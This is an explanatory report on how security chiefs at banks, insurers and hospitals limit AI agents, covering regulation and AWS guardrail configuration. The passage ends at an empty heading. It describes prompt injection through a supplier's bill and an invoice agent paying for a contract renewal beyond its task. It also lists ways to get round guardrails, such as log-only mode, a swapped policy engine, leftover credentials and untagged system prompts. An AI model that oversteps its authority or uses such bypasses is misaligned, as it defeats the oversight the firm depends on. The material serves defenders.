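# How security chiefs in regulated firms set and enforce limits on AI agents built by their developers

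## Agents, guardrails and the security office

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling other programs. Banks, insurers, hospitals and other regulated firms let many of their own teams build agents, which read customer records, query internal systems and take actions such as paying a bill or changing a ledger entry. The builders, who may be software developers or a business department, decide what an agent is for and write its instructions. But in many regulated firms, the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting the firm's systems and data, sets limits that builders cannot change. These limits, usually called guardrails, should hold whatever steps the model chooses.

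### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, builders wrap it in an ordinary program, the harness, which runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from the builder's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to another system, such as "pay this invoice". The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, and one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls before then.

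A bank might allow its invoice agent to pay approved suppliers up to 10,000 euros. A supplier emails a bill for 4,200 euros, and the harness places the bill's text in the prompt. The model requests the matching purchase order, and the harness fetches it from the purchasing system. The figures agree, so the model requests a payment. The payment system returns a confirmation, and the model writes a note for the accounts department. Nobody at the bank fixed this sequence of steps in advance, and a different bill might produce a different sequence.

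The bill, the purchase order and the builder's instructions all reach the model as text in one prompt. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. This is called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster could add a line to a PDF bill saying that the supplier has a new bank account. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) reports that newer models resist these attacks better and that the success rate keeps falling without reaching zero. Clinton gives no figures and is deputy CISO at Anthropic, which sells such models. Even if the report is right, a bank that processes thousands of outside documents has to plan for some attacks succeeding.

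### What a valid credential leaves open

The agent reaches the payment system with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves which account is making the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for CISOs, points out that a valid credential gives access to a system but doesn't determine which actions the firm has authorised there. In its example, an invoice agent much like the bank's finds that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to pay for the renewal so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but renewing the subscription commits the firm to a contract, and making contracts is not part of the agent's job.

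According to OpenAI, an employee in the same position would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone with more authority. Conventional payment software would stop because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. The comparison is slightly generous to the employee, since people also renew things without asking. Conventional software stops only because it is rigid, and it might also stop at a genuine bill with a misspelt supplier name. Firms build agents to avoid that rigidity, but the flexibility that lets an agent handle the misspelling also lets it treat a contract as a routine payment.

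OpenAI's remedy is to tie the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for any new commitment. For the bank, a rule that checks only suppliers and amounts is therefore too coarse. It must also check whether the payment settles a bill that someone at the bank has already approved. It should get this information from the purchasing system, not from the agent, which could attach a plausible invoice number to the renewal.

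The 10,000-euro limit has a second gap. An agent could make fifty payments of 9,900 euros, each within the limit, and move 495,000 euros in total. In the preprint *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026), of the company Kamiwaza, argues that this is a general problem because existing authorisation systems judge one request at a time, while an agent can cause harm through a sequence of steps that are each permitted. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and later send a message outside the firm; either step may be harmless alone.

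Security staff therefore need a measure of what an agent could do in total. One is its blast radius, the harm it could still do after its controls have taken effect. OpenAI suggests also asking what the most consequential outcome is that the agent can complete before someone or something else must make an independent decision. If the bank caps each payment but sets no daily total, its invoice agent could pay out far more than 10,000 euros before that point.

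### Rules, filters and access limits

People use the word "guardrail" for mechanisms that sit in different places and fail in different ways.

A rule on actions applies to the tool call. Before a payment request reaches the payment system, a program checks that the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is no more than 10,000 euros, then allows or refuses the call. A rule can also remove an action entirely. Clinton gives the examples of an agent that may draft emails but never send them, and of taking the delete command off an agent's list of tools so that it can't request a deletion. Such a rule gives the same answer every time for the same facts, so the firm can test it. But it uses only the facts that the request contains or the firm supplies, which is how the subscription renewal gets past it.

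A content filter is a classifier or pattern matcher that screens the model's inputs or outputs. It might search an incoming bill for hidden instructions, or an outgoing email for account numbers. Exact rules for language are often impossible to write, so a filter will let some attacks through and block some legitimate documents. OpenAI makes a related distinction between enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, and advisory checks, such as a second model that flags doubtful cases. It advises never relying on an advisory check alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

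An access limit determines which systems, data and network addresses an agent can reach. An invoice agent with no route to the personnel database cannot leak salaries from it, however an attacker words the request. Clinton considers a list of permitted network destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction still cannot send stolen data to the attacker. The list protects against data theft but does less against the fraudster with the false bank account, because the money would leave through the payment system, which the agent must reach to do its job.

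Builders can also write "never pay more than 10,000 euros" into the prompt. Only the model carries out this instruction, so it is not a rule, a filter or an access limit in the sense above. Bolin explains that each item in Codex's initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight its content should have. That weight is a matter of degree, and the model still generates its next tool call from the whole prompt. If that call is for 12,000 euros, a harness with no check of its own will execute it. When a long task pushes the conversation past a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, which may not fully preserve a limit that a user typed early on.

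Codex's prompt describes the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex runs commands, but this description only informs the model. The sandbox itself enforces the limits, and only on Codex's own command-line tool. Tools that connect from outside have to enforce their own limits. OpenAI warns in its guide that "instructions alone are a weak defense."

Limits based on what a model seems able to do are no safer. Clinton recounts that in November 2025 Anthropic moved an internal agent that helps with system failures from one Claude model to the next, without changing anything else, including its tools, permissions and prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause and, with no human yet present, asked a second agent over the office chat system to write a fix. No one had planned for that, but the better model had found a new use for permissions it already had. The fix still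 went to a person for review before it reached production, because that requirement did not depend on how capable the first agent was. This is one firm's account of its own system.

### Who sets the limits

The security office, meaning the CISO and the staff who set and run the firm's security controls, does not usually build the agents it limits. Clinton argues that refusing agents outright leads employees to connect them without telling anyone, so the office can neither watch nor stop them, while approving them without controls leads to incidents. On this view, the CISO's job is to make the risk visible and limit it, so that people with the authority to accept it can do so deliberately.

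This job goes to someone other than the builders to maintain separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive process so that no single person or team controls all of it. Accounts departments have long applied it by having one person add a supplier and another release the payment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a version in its catalogue of security controls, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces. That version covers splitting functions among different individuals or roles, and under it staff who administer access should not also administer audit. At the bank, the builder of the invoice agent should not write its payment limit, and the security engineer who edits the limit should not be able to erase the record of the edit.

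Regulated firms, banks above all, often describe the wider division of labour with the three lines model. In the version the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published in 2020, the first line is the people who deliver products and services and manage the risks of doing so; an agent's builders belong here. The second line provides expertise, monitoring and challenge on risk, and the IIA names information and technology security as one subject it may cover. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and accountable to the board. The IIA's *Statements of Position* lists a replacement for the 2020 text, dated 8 July 2026. The revision keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary from the accounting firm CRI.

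The security office fits this scheme less neatly than diagrams suggest. In the 2020 text, the lines are roles rather than departments, one team may hold roles in both the first and second lines, and second-line staff are never fully independent of management. A security office that writes the payment limit, runs the software that enforces it and then reports on how well it works is doing both operational work and oversight, so someone else, in practice internal audit, has to check the result.

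### Older ideas behind the design

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences kept outsiders away but did not protect against a legitimate user who wrote a hostile program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a list of what is authorised every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write".

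Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. He measured GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large to verify.

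The size requirement is especially restrictive for agents. Nobody can test a large language model completely, so a limit placed in the model or its prompt fails the requirement, while a short program that checks a payment against a few rules may meet it. Ensuring that the check always runs is harder, because it means closing every other route from the agent to the payment system. Anderson also stated that the concept depends on reliable identification of users and protected communications. Even a perfect monitor enforces only the rules on its list, so if the entry for the invoice agent is "may pay approved suppliers", the monitor will allow the subscription renewal.

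NIST's later work supplied the other half of the design, separating the decision from its enforcement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that a successful login does not make later requests valid. In its model, a policy engine decides whether to grant access, a policy administrator passes the decision on, and an enforcement point opens or closes the connection. A bank can then keep one set of rules and place enforcement points in front of many systems. Rose and colleagues want enforcement as close to the protected resource as possible. They explain why with the example of an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint counts as trusted and the checkpoint can do nothing more about them.

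Their model grants access by session, with further checks during the session. An agent could make all fifty of its 9,900-euro payments in a single session, so Tallam moves the access decision to each step the agent takes. The controls below also operate at each step.

### One payment from start to finish

The 4,200-euro bill passes through the bank's controls in roughly this order.

1. Before the agent handles any bills, the security office approves it and enters it in a registry, the bank's inventory of agents, with a named owner. The agent gets an account of its own, distinct from any employee's.
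2. The bill arrives, and a content filter screens its text for hidden instructions before the harness adds it to the prompt.
3. The model proposes a tool call to pay the supplier 4,200 euros. So far it has produced only text, and no money has moved.
4. The call goes to a gateway, a checkpoint that the bank's agents share, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine compares the call with the security office's rules, which the bank might write in a language such as Cedar, and answers allow or deny. It refuses whatever no rule permits, a principle known as default deny.
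5. If the answer is allow, the agent's side receives a short-lived credential for this task and this system. Network controls block routes to systems that the task does not require.
6. The payment system applies its own threshold, in line with OpenAI's advice to place a control as close as possible to the effect it limits.
7. A log records the request, the decision and the result, and the loop continues. If the payments start to look wrong, security staff can stop the agent with a kill switch. They must also revoke its credentials, because a token that another service already holds may outlive the agent that requested it.

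The subscription renewal would begin with the same checks. The filter would find no hidden instruction in it, the supplier would be on the approved list, and the price would be under every threshold. The policy engine would stop it only if the rules also required a bill that someone at the bank had approved, and the renewal would then wait for someone allowed to sign contracts.

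## What regulators require

None of the main rules for banks, insurers, brokers and hospitals in the EU, the United States and Singapore makes the CISO in particular the owner of guardrails on AI agents. Of the rules compared here, only New York's requires a firm to have a CISO. Several support parts of the arrangement. Some separate control of a system from the people who run or change it, some make a particular person responsible for security, and a few mention agents by name, but no binding rule does all three. Most of the binding texts predate agents and refer to "systems", "users" or "software", so firms have to work out how to apply them to agents.

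### Keeping control apart from the builders

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to requiring that someone other than the builders control an agent. Since January 2025 it has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU, covering risks from information and communication technology (ICT). Article 6(4), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, requires every firm except the very smallest to assign the management and oversight of ICT risk to a control function independent enough to avoid conflicts of interest. The firm must also keep ICT risk management, control and internal audit separate from one another, using the three lines model or a comparable model of its own.

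Article 6(4) does not mention builders, so a bank could comply with it while the builders of the invoice agent set their own 10,000-euro limit, provided an independent function oversaw how they managed the risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which supplements DORA with more detailed rules, is stricter. It requires a firm's security policies to specify how the firm segregates duties. Its Article 17 requires whoever approves a change to software or to a security parameter to be independent of those who request the change and those who implement it. The payment limit probably counts as a security parameter, since it restricts what the agent can do. If so, the builders may request a limit of 20,000 euros but may not approve it. The approver could be the CISO, a risk department or a change board.

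US banks adopted a similar practice after the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models in 2011. The regulators used "model" to mean a quantitative method, such as a credit score. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, recommended that people who neither developed nor used a model, and had no stake in the result, check whether it was sound. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks and their service providers relied heavily on this guidance. As a result, many banks already have a team whose job is to challenge what colleagues have built.

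On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rescinded SR 11-7 and issued a replacement. The OCC's bulletin announcing the new text, *Model Risk Management* (2026), lists validation, monitoring, governance and clear roles among the principles of good practice. But the replacement sets no enforceable standards, so it does not itself require banks to keep independent validators. The OCC states that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

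US banks have firmer obligations under the Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards, which implement a 1999 law on customer data. The guidelines require a bank to consider separation of duties for staff with access to customer information, and to adopt it where appropriate. They also call for regular tests of key security controls, which people independent of those who develop or maintain the security programme should conduct or review. For the invoice agent, someone outside the security office should therefore test the payment rule or review the tests.

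In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk. They asked for an independent review of an AI system before deployment, as well as a technology and cybersecurity review, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* reports that the draft also expected firms to make a designated control function responsible for finding out where they use AI. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The controls listed in The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) include testing, human oversight, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management, but not independent review. A newspaper's list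 is weak evidence that MAS dropped independent review, so a firm in Singapore would need to check the final text before relying on the draft.

### The officer in charge

New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, covers banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. All but some small firms must designate a CISO to oversee and implement their cybersecurity programme and enforce their cybersecurity policy. The CISO reports in writing to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year. The CISO and the firm's highest-ranking executive both sign its annual statement of compliance.

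Two sections of this regulation that involve the CISO matter for agents. Section 500.8 requires a firm to have written standards for secure in-house software development, which the CISO or a qualified deputy must review at least once a year. This gives the CISO a say in how developers work but doesn't require the CISO to approve each application. Section 500.7 requires a firm to restrict each user's access to what the user's job requires, keep the number of privileged accounts low, review all access privileges at least once a year and remove those that nobody needs. The firm is responsible for meeting these requirements, and the CISO is responsible for enforcing the policy that implements them.

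A guardrail is therefore a New York CISO's responsibility if the firm writes it into its cybersecurity policy. A limit that keeps the invoice agent out of the personnel database would naturally go there. The rule that every payment must settle a bill someone has approved, which would have stopped the subscription renewal, is harder to place. It resembles a financial control, and a firm could leave it to the finance department without breaching the regulation. The regulation also does not require the CISO to be independent of the people who build software, although the largest firms it covers must have their cybersecurity programmes independently audited.

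The Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires each US hospital, health insurer or other covered organisation to identify a comparable officer, called a security official, who is responsible for developing and implementing the policies that protect electronic health information. The official need not be a CISO, and in a small clinic may be the office manager. The rule does not require the official to be independent of the people who build software. It also covers only health information, so it would not cover an agent that orders cleaning supplies and cannot reach patient data.

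Other rules place responsibility with the firm's leadership. DORA gives ultimate responsibility for ICT risk to the management body, usually the board, and lets the firm choose who heads the control function. Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, says in its online guidance, *DORA*, that the CISO may perform the ICT risk control function if the position is independent enough to satisfy Article 6(4). The FMA adds that it can assess a firm's structure only case by case. MAS also holds the board and senior management responsible. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) quotes MAS as accepting existing governance structures where they provide adequate oversight, so a firm doesn't have to create an AI committee.

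### Whether the rules reach agents

DORA covers AI agents because it defines ICT assets to include any software in the systems a financial firm uses. The definition also covers the gateway and the policy engine. Article 9 limits access to these assets to what "legitimate and approved functions and activities" require. That wording suits agents unusually well because it refers to what the firm has approved.

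HIPAA's Security Rule, as adopted in 2003, applies to AI agents even though it doesn't mention AI. It requires systems holding electronic health information to admit only "persons or software programs" with access rights. An agent that reads patient records is a software program, so a hospital must decide what access to grant it.

New York's wording is harder to apply to agents. The regulation ties ordinary access to a user's job and defines authorised users as people. However, its definition of a privileged account includes service accounts, which programs use, if they can perform security functions such as creating other accounts or changing a system's configuration. An agent that repairs servers would probably fall under this definition, while the invoice agent, which only reads bills and requests payments, might not. The department's October 2024 letter on AI and cybersecurity explained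 how firms should apply the existing regulation and added no requirements. It concentrated on deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks and data theft rather than on agents that act for the firm.

The new US model-risk guidance, by contrast, excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that rests on no statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank applied both exclusions literally, the guidance would not cover its invoice agent, which is agentic AI, or the policy engine that checks the payments, which follows fixed rules. It might cover a content filter, if the filter were a conventional statistical classifier that estimated how likely a bill was to contain hidden instructions.

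The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the agencies for leaving banks to sort out agentic AI for themselves. That criticism of the guidance is fair, but its exclusion of agentic AI does not exempt agents from the information-security guidelines, which protect customer data whatever software handles it. The agencies also plan to ask banks about their use of generative and agentic AI. Three months after the bulletin, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

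FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that an AI agent may act without human approval or beyond the authority its user intended, and that a long chain of steps can make the outcome hard to trace. The report suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require a person's involvement, how to track the agent's actions, and how to limit its behaviour. It creates no new obligations, but FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, requires firms to have a supervisory system with a registered principal responsible for each type of business. This duty applies whether staff or software does the work. A registered principal is a licensed business supervisor and rarely a security specialist.

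The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone furthest in setting expectations that name agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a timeline of the policy, describes the final guidelines as covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The Straits Times reports that each firm should keep an inventory of its AI uses, listing the approved modes of use and the people accountable, and should consider a system's autonomy when assessing its risk. Basic policies are enough for low-risk uses such as proofreading emails, but decisions on credit or insurance need stricter controls. Firms remain accountable for AI built by outside companies.

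According to The Business Times, firms should meet the guidelines' sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on controls across a system's life and on staff and technology by 7 October 2028. The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition. A firm that ignores MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS may take the failure into account when it assesses the firm's risk.

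MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. Any such guidance could draw on *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a white paper that MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published in July 2026. It proposes a framework for governing agents' actions as they happen. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) calls the framework industry-developed, so firms may use it for ideas, but it is not part of the October guidelines.

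### The EU AI Act and human oversight

The EU AI Act classifies systems by use. An agent that decides whether a person gets a loan or how much they pay for health insurance will generally count as high-risk and fall under the Act's strictest duties, but one that pays suppliers' bills will not, however much money it moves.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system under their own authority. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system. If they suspect a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months,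 and tell employees and people affected by certain decisions that the system is being used. A bank meets the monitoring duty if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial law.

A firm whose own developers build the agent and put it into service is usually also a provider, with further duties on design, documentation and cybersecurity. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. The Act does not require the firm's security office to review what the developers build, or the people who oversee a system to work in a different department from those who built it.

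The EU postponed these duties in an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply to high-risk uses such as lending and recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

By then, the oversight that Article 26 describes may be difficult to provide for agents. *Managing the Risks of Agentic AI Requires a Lens of Its Own* (Weldon, 2026) quotes a consultation report in which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, describes real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical as their use grows. If a bank's agents make thousands of tool calls an hour, nobody can approve each one. The people assigned to oversee them will depend on automatic rules to stop most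 bad actions and flag doubtful ones for review. The Act therefore gives a firm a practical reason to build guardrails for high-risk agents, though it doesn't prescribe who should own the guardrails.

### Voluntary standards

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. The programme promotes US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the concept paper may lead to a demonstration of how firms can apply existing identity standards to agents. The initiative does not appear to have produced a finished agent standard by October 2026.

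Pillsbury stresses that the work is not binding, but adds that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers put in contracts. A bank might therefore adopt a future NIST standard well before any law required it. For now, the initiative does not assign responsibility for agents to any officer.

### What is law and what is inference

| Rule and its force in October 2026 | Independent of builders? | Responsible officer? | Reaches agents? |
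|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: binding | Partly: independent control function and approval of changes | No named officer; management body has ultimate responsibility | Yes, as software |
| 23 NYCRR 500: binding | No general requirement; independent audits at the largest firms | CISO | Partly, through general wording |
| US model-risk guidance: not enforceable | Validation is a principle, not a duty | None | No, expressly excluded |
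| US information-security guidelines: binding | Testers independent of those who run the security programme | None; board oversees | Yes, where customer data is involved |
| FINRA oversight report: no new duties | No | None; Rule 3110 requires registered principals | Yes, by name |
| MAS guidelines: expectations from 2027 and 2028 | Draft asked for independent review before deployment | Board and senior management | Yes, by name |
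| HIPAA Security Rule: binding | No | Security official | Yes, where health data is involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 26: law, with duties postponed | No | None; competent people must oversee use | Only in high-risk uses |
| NIST initiative: voluntary | No requirement | None | Yes, its subject |

None of these texts requires a shared gateway, a policy engine or a kill switch for a firm's agents. Firms infer the need for such controls from what the texts do require. An EU bank, for example, must limit access to approved activities and keep approval of changes independent, so it may decide that one central set of rules is easier to defend to a supervisor than separate sets written by each team. The texts support a registry of agents more directly. MAS expects an inventory with accountable people, and New York requires an inventory of information systems that records an owner for each.

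The choice of the CISO is also an inference, and partly a matter of convenience. Security offices already manage accounts, network access and logs, and in New York the CISO is already responsible for the cybersecurity programme. But independence rules can be a reason not to give the CISO every role. If an EU bank's CISO set and enforced the invoice agent's payment limit and also headed the ICT risk control function, that would create the conflict of interest that Article 6(4) of DORA requires the bank to avoid. The bank could have the security office run the gateway and a separate risk team oversee it, or make the finance department responsible for the limit and have the security office approve changes. Either arrangement could satisfy DORA if the roles were independent enough. A US hospital has more freedom, because HIPAA does not prevent the team that builds an agent from also writing its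 limits, provided the hospital's security official takes responsibility for the policies that protect patient data.

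## How builders are kept from changing the rules

Builders who can't edit the invoice agent's 10,000-euro limit may still be able to get around it by switching off the gateway's checks, approving their own exception or sending payments straight to the payment system. To prevent this, a firm has to divide up control over everything that determines whether a rule applies.

### Five powers over a rule

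One person has to write the payment limit, and another should approve its text. The limit has no effect until an administrator attaches it to a gateway or an account. Other people may be able to exempt a particular agent from the limit or read the gateway's logs. A bank might divide these powers as follows.

| Power | Who should hold it | What builders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a rule | Security office, with the finance department for payment rules; builders may propose changes | Raise their own payment limit |
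| Approving a rule | Someone who neither requested the change nor will put it into effect | Approve their own request |
| Attaching a rule to a gateway or account | The team that runs the gateway, which builds no agents | Detach the rule or substitute a weaker one |
| Granting an exception | The manager who answers for the risk, with the security office's agreement | Exempt their agent indefinitely |
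| Reading the logs | Security monitoring staff and internal audit; builders see their own agent's entries | See other teams' customer data and learn which calls escape notice |

No regulator prescribes this exact division of duties, but it would satisfy the EU rule on independent approval of changes.

Commercial products don't always separate the power to build agents from the power to set their rules. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway for agents' tool calls as part of its AgentCore service, and in March 2026 it released a policy engine for the gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) presents the engine as a way for security, compliance and operations teams to set rules without modifying an agent's code. But the sample administrator role in AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* lets its holder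 create, change and delete gateways, policy engines and rules. If a bank gave builders this role so that they could set up a gateway, the builders would control the rules too. AWS also offers a ready-made full-access permission that would have much the same effect.

A bank can split the rule-writing role because AWS has one permission for writing rules that cover a single gateway and another for rules that cover all gateways. The security office could keep the wider permission and give a business unit's administrators the narrower one. AWS says these permissions mainly control the kind of rule a person may write, so the bank would need other permissions to restrict each unit to its own gateway.

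### How the separation fails

Suppose the invoice agent's builders are allowed to update the gateway because they sometimes need to add a tool. One gateway setting determines whether it enforces the policy engine's decisions or only logs them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that in log-only mode the engine still evaluates every call, but the gateway doesn't block any based on the result. A builder who switched the gateway to this mode would lift the payment limit without editing the rule.

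The command that updates a gateway also sets which policy engine it uses, as an example from AWS shows. Builders could therefore point the gateway at a second engine whose only rule permits everything. The security company Trend Micro notes that the command requires the gateway's whole configuration, so a builder who adds a tool and forgets to include the engine may detach it by accident.

Locking the gateway doesn't help if the agent can reach the tool by another route. The builders' code may still contain a payment-system password from before the bank had a gateway, which the agent could use to pay a bill without the request reaching the policy engine. Builders with permission to create gateways could also connect the payment system to a new one that has no policy engine. The payment system must therefore refuse requests that don't come through the approved gateway.

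### Layers that can only narrow

A large bank usually has several layers of rules. The firm sets limits for all agents, a business unit adds its own, and a builder decides what a particular agent needs. The builder can safely control the last layer if the agent may do only what every layer permits.

The agent may take an action only if the firm, the business unit and the builder all permit it.

| Action | Firm (F) | Business unit (U) | Builder (B) | May the agent do it? |
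|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch a purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay an approved bill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Email a supplier | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The builder has left payments out while testing the agent, and can add them later because the firm and the unit both permit them. The builder has also listed emails and changes to bank details, but this has no effect because the firm and the unit do not both permit them. The firm and the unit have only three permitted actions in common, so the agent can never have any others, whatever the builder lists. In symbols, F ∩ U ∩ B ⊆ F ∩ U for every B.

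Limits on amounts combine the same way, and the lowest one applies. If the firm allows payments up to 10,000 euros, the accounts department 5,000 and the builder 20,000, the agent can pay up to 5,000. It could still pay the supplier's 4,200-euro bill.

AWS uses this logic for access to its own cloud services. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains that a request may have to satisfy an organisation-wide policy, a permissions boundary and the policy that grants a user or role its permissions. A boundary caps what one user or role can do but grants no permissions. In one example, a user called Shirley has a boundary that allows three services and a policy that allows her only to create new users. Creating users isn't covered by the boundary, so she can do nothing.

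In another AWS example, an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users only if he attaches a boundary she has written. He can't edit or remove the boundary, and if he forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the user. The bank could let its builders create accounts for agents under the same restrictions. AWS points out that Zhang can create a user with access to stored files that he can't reach himself. The bank therefore has to set a ceiling on the agent's access, since an agent could otherwise have more access than its builder.

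These permissions boundaries do not block every action they omit. A resource in AWS, such as a stored password, can have its own policy listing who may use it. If that policy grants access directly to a user, or to a role's current session, the boundary blocks that access only if it explicitly denies the action. The bank should therefore explicitly deny anything an agent must never do, and builders should not control the policies on sensitive resources.

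Explicit denials matter in AWS's agent gateway too, because its policy engine allows a call if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. If the firm's rules don't cover changes to bank details, a builder can add a rule to the same engine that permits them. The builder's rule would have no effect if the firm had a rule forbidding those changes. To keep builders from widening the limits, the firm must either stop them from adding permissions to the engine or write each central limit as a prohibition.

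### Organisation-wide policies in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers call language models. Its "guardrails" filter content, so they can't enforce payment limits. Since 3 April 2026, customers have been able to impose a guardrail on all their accounts from one place, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026).

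The feature relies on AWS Organizations, which arranges a firm's accounts in a tree, with the root at the top, organisational units below it and individual accounts at the ends. One management account controls the organisation. An administrator creates the guardrail in that account and saves a numbered version that other accounts can't change. The administrator then writes a policy that refers to this version and attaches it to the root, a unit or an account. Every account below that point inherits the policy. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*, the guardrail must exist in each AWS region where the firm wants to enforce it.

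An account can add its own guardrail to the central one, and a builder can name a third in a request. Bedrock applies all three and uses the strictest setting where they overlap, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). Text gets through only if all three allow it, so builders can add filters without weakening the central guardrail.

The policies that assign these guardrails combine less strictly. The general rules in AWS's *Inheritance operators* let a policy lower in the tree overwrite values it inherits from above. A policy on the accounts department's unit could therefore replace the root's guardrail with a weaker one. An administrator can prevent this with a control in the root policy that stops lower policies from changing its values, but AWS's sample Bedrock policy doesn't include one. Builders in ordinary accounts can't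 exploit this, because AWS allows only the management account to create these policies. Someone with access to the management account could still weaken the guardrail for a single unit, perhaps by mistake.

The mistake would be easy to make because AWS's service control policies, which limit permissions across an organisation, work differently. AWS's *Understanding management policy inheritance* explains that an action is available only if those policies explicitly allow it at every level from the root to the account. An administrator used to them might assume that a Bedrock policy at the root is equally hard to weaken.

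Builders can also avoid some screening if the central policy allows it. Bedrock lets the program calling a model tag the parts of a prompt that need screening. By default the central guardrail ignores the tags and screens everything, but an administrator can choose a "selective" setting that follows them. For the system prompt, which usually holds the builder's instructions, selective screening checks nothing if there are no tags. AWS's sample policy uses this setting for system prompts. If the bank copied it, the filter would not check a supplier's bill that a builder placed in the system prompt without a tag.

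A mistake in the central policy can affect every team at once. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect or malformed guardrail identifier will make all Bedrock calls fail across the organisation the policy covers. If an administrator at the bank mistyped one character of the identifier in a policy attached to the root, the invoice agent and every other agent that uses Bedrock would stop. Their builders could not fix the problem because they cannot change the policy. Models that don't support guardrails, including embedding models, which convert text into numbers for searching, will also return errors unless the administrator excludes them.

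AWS advises attaching a policy to a few accounts first. Administrators should then check representative accounts' effective policies, which combine everything each account inherits. For an agent that pays bills, stopping is probably better than running without a filter, but it may be worse for a hospital agent that alerts nurses to urgent test results.

### Settings that developers cannot override

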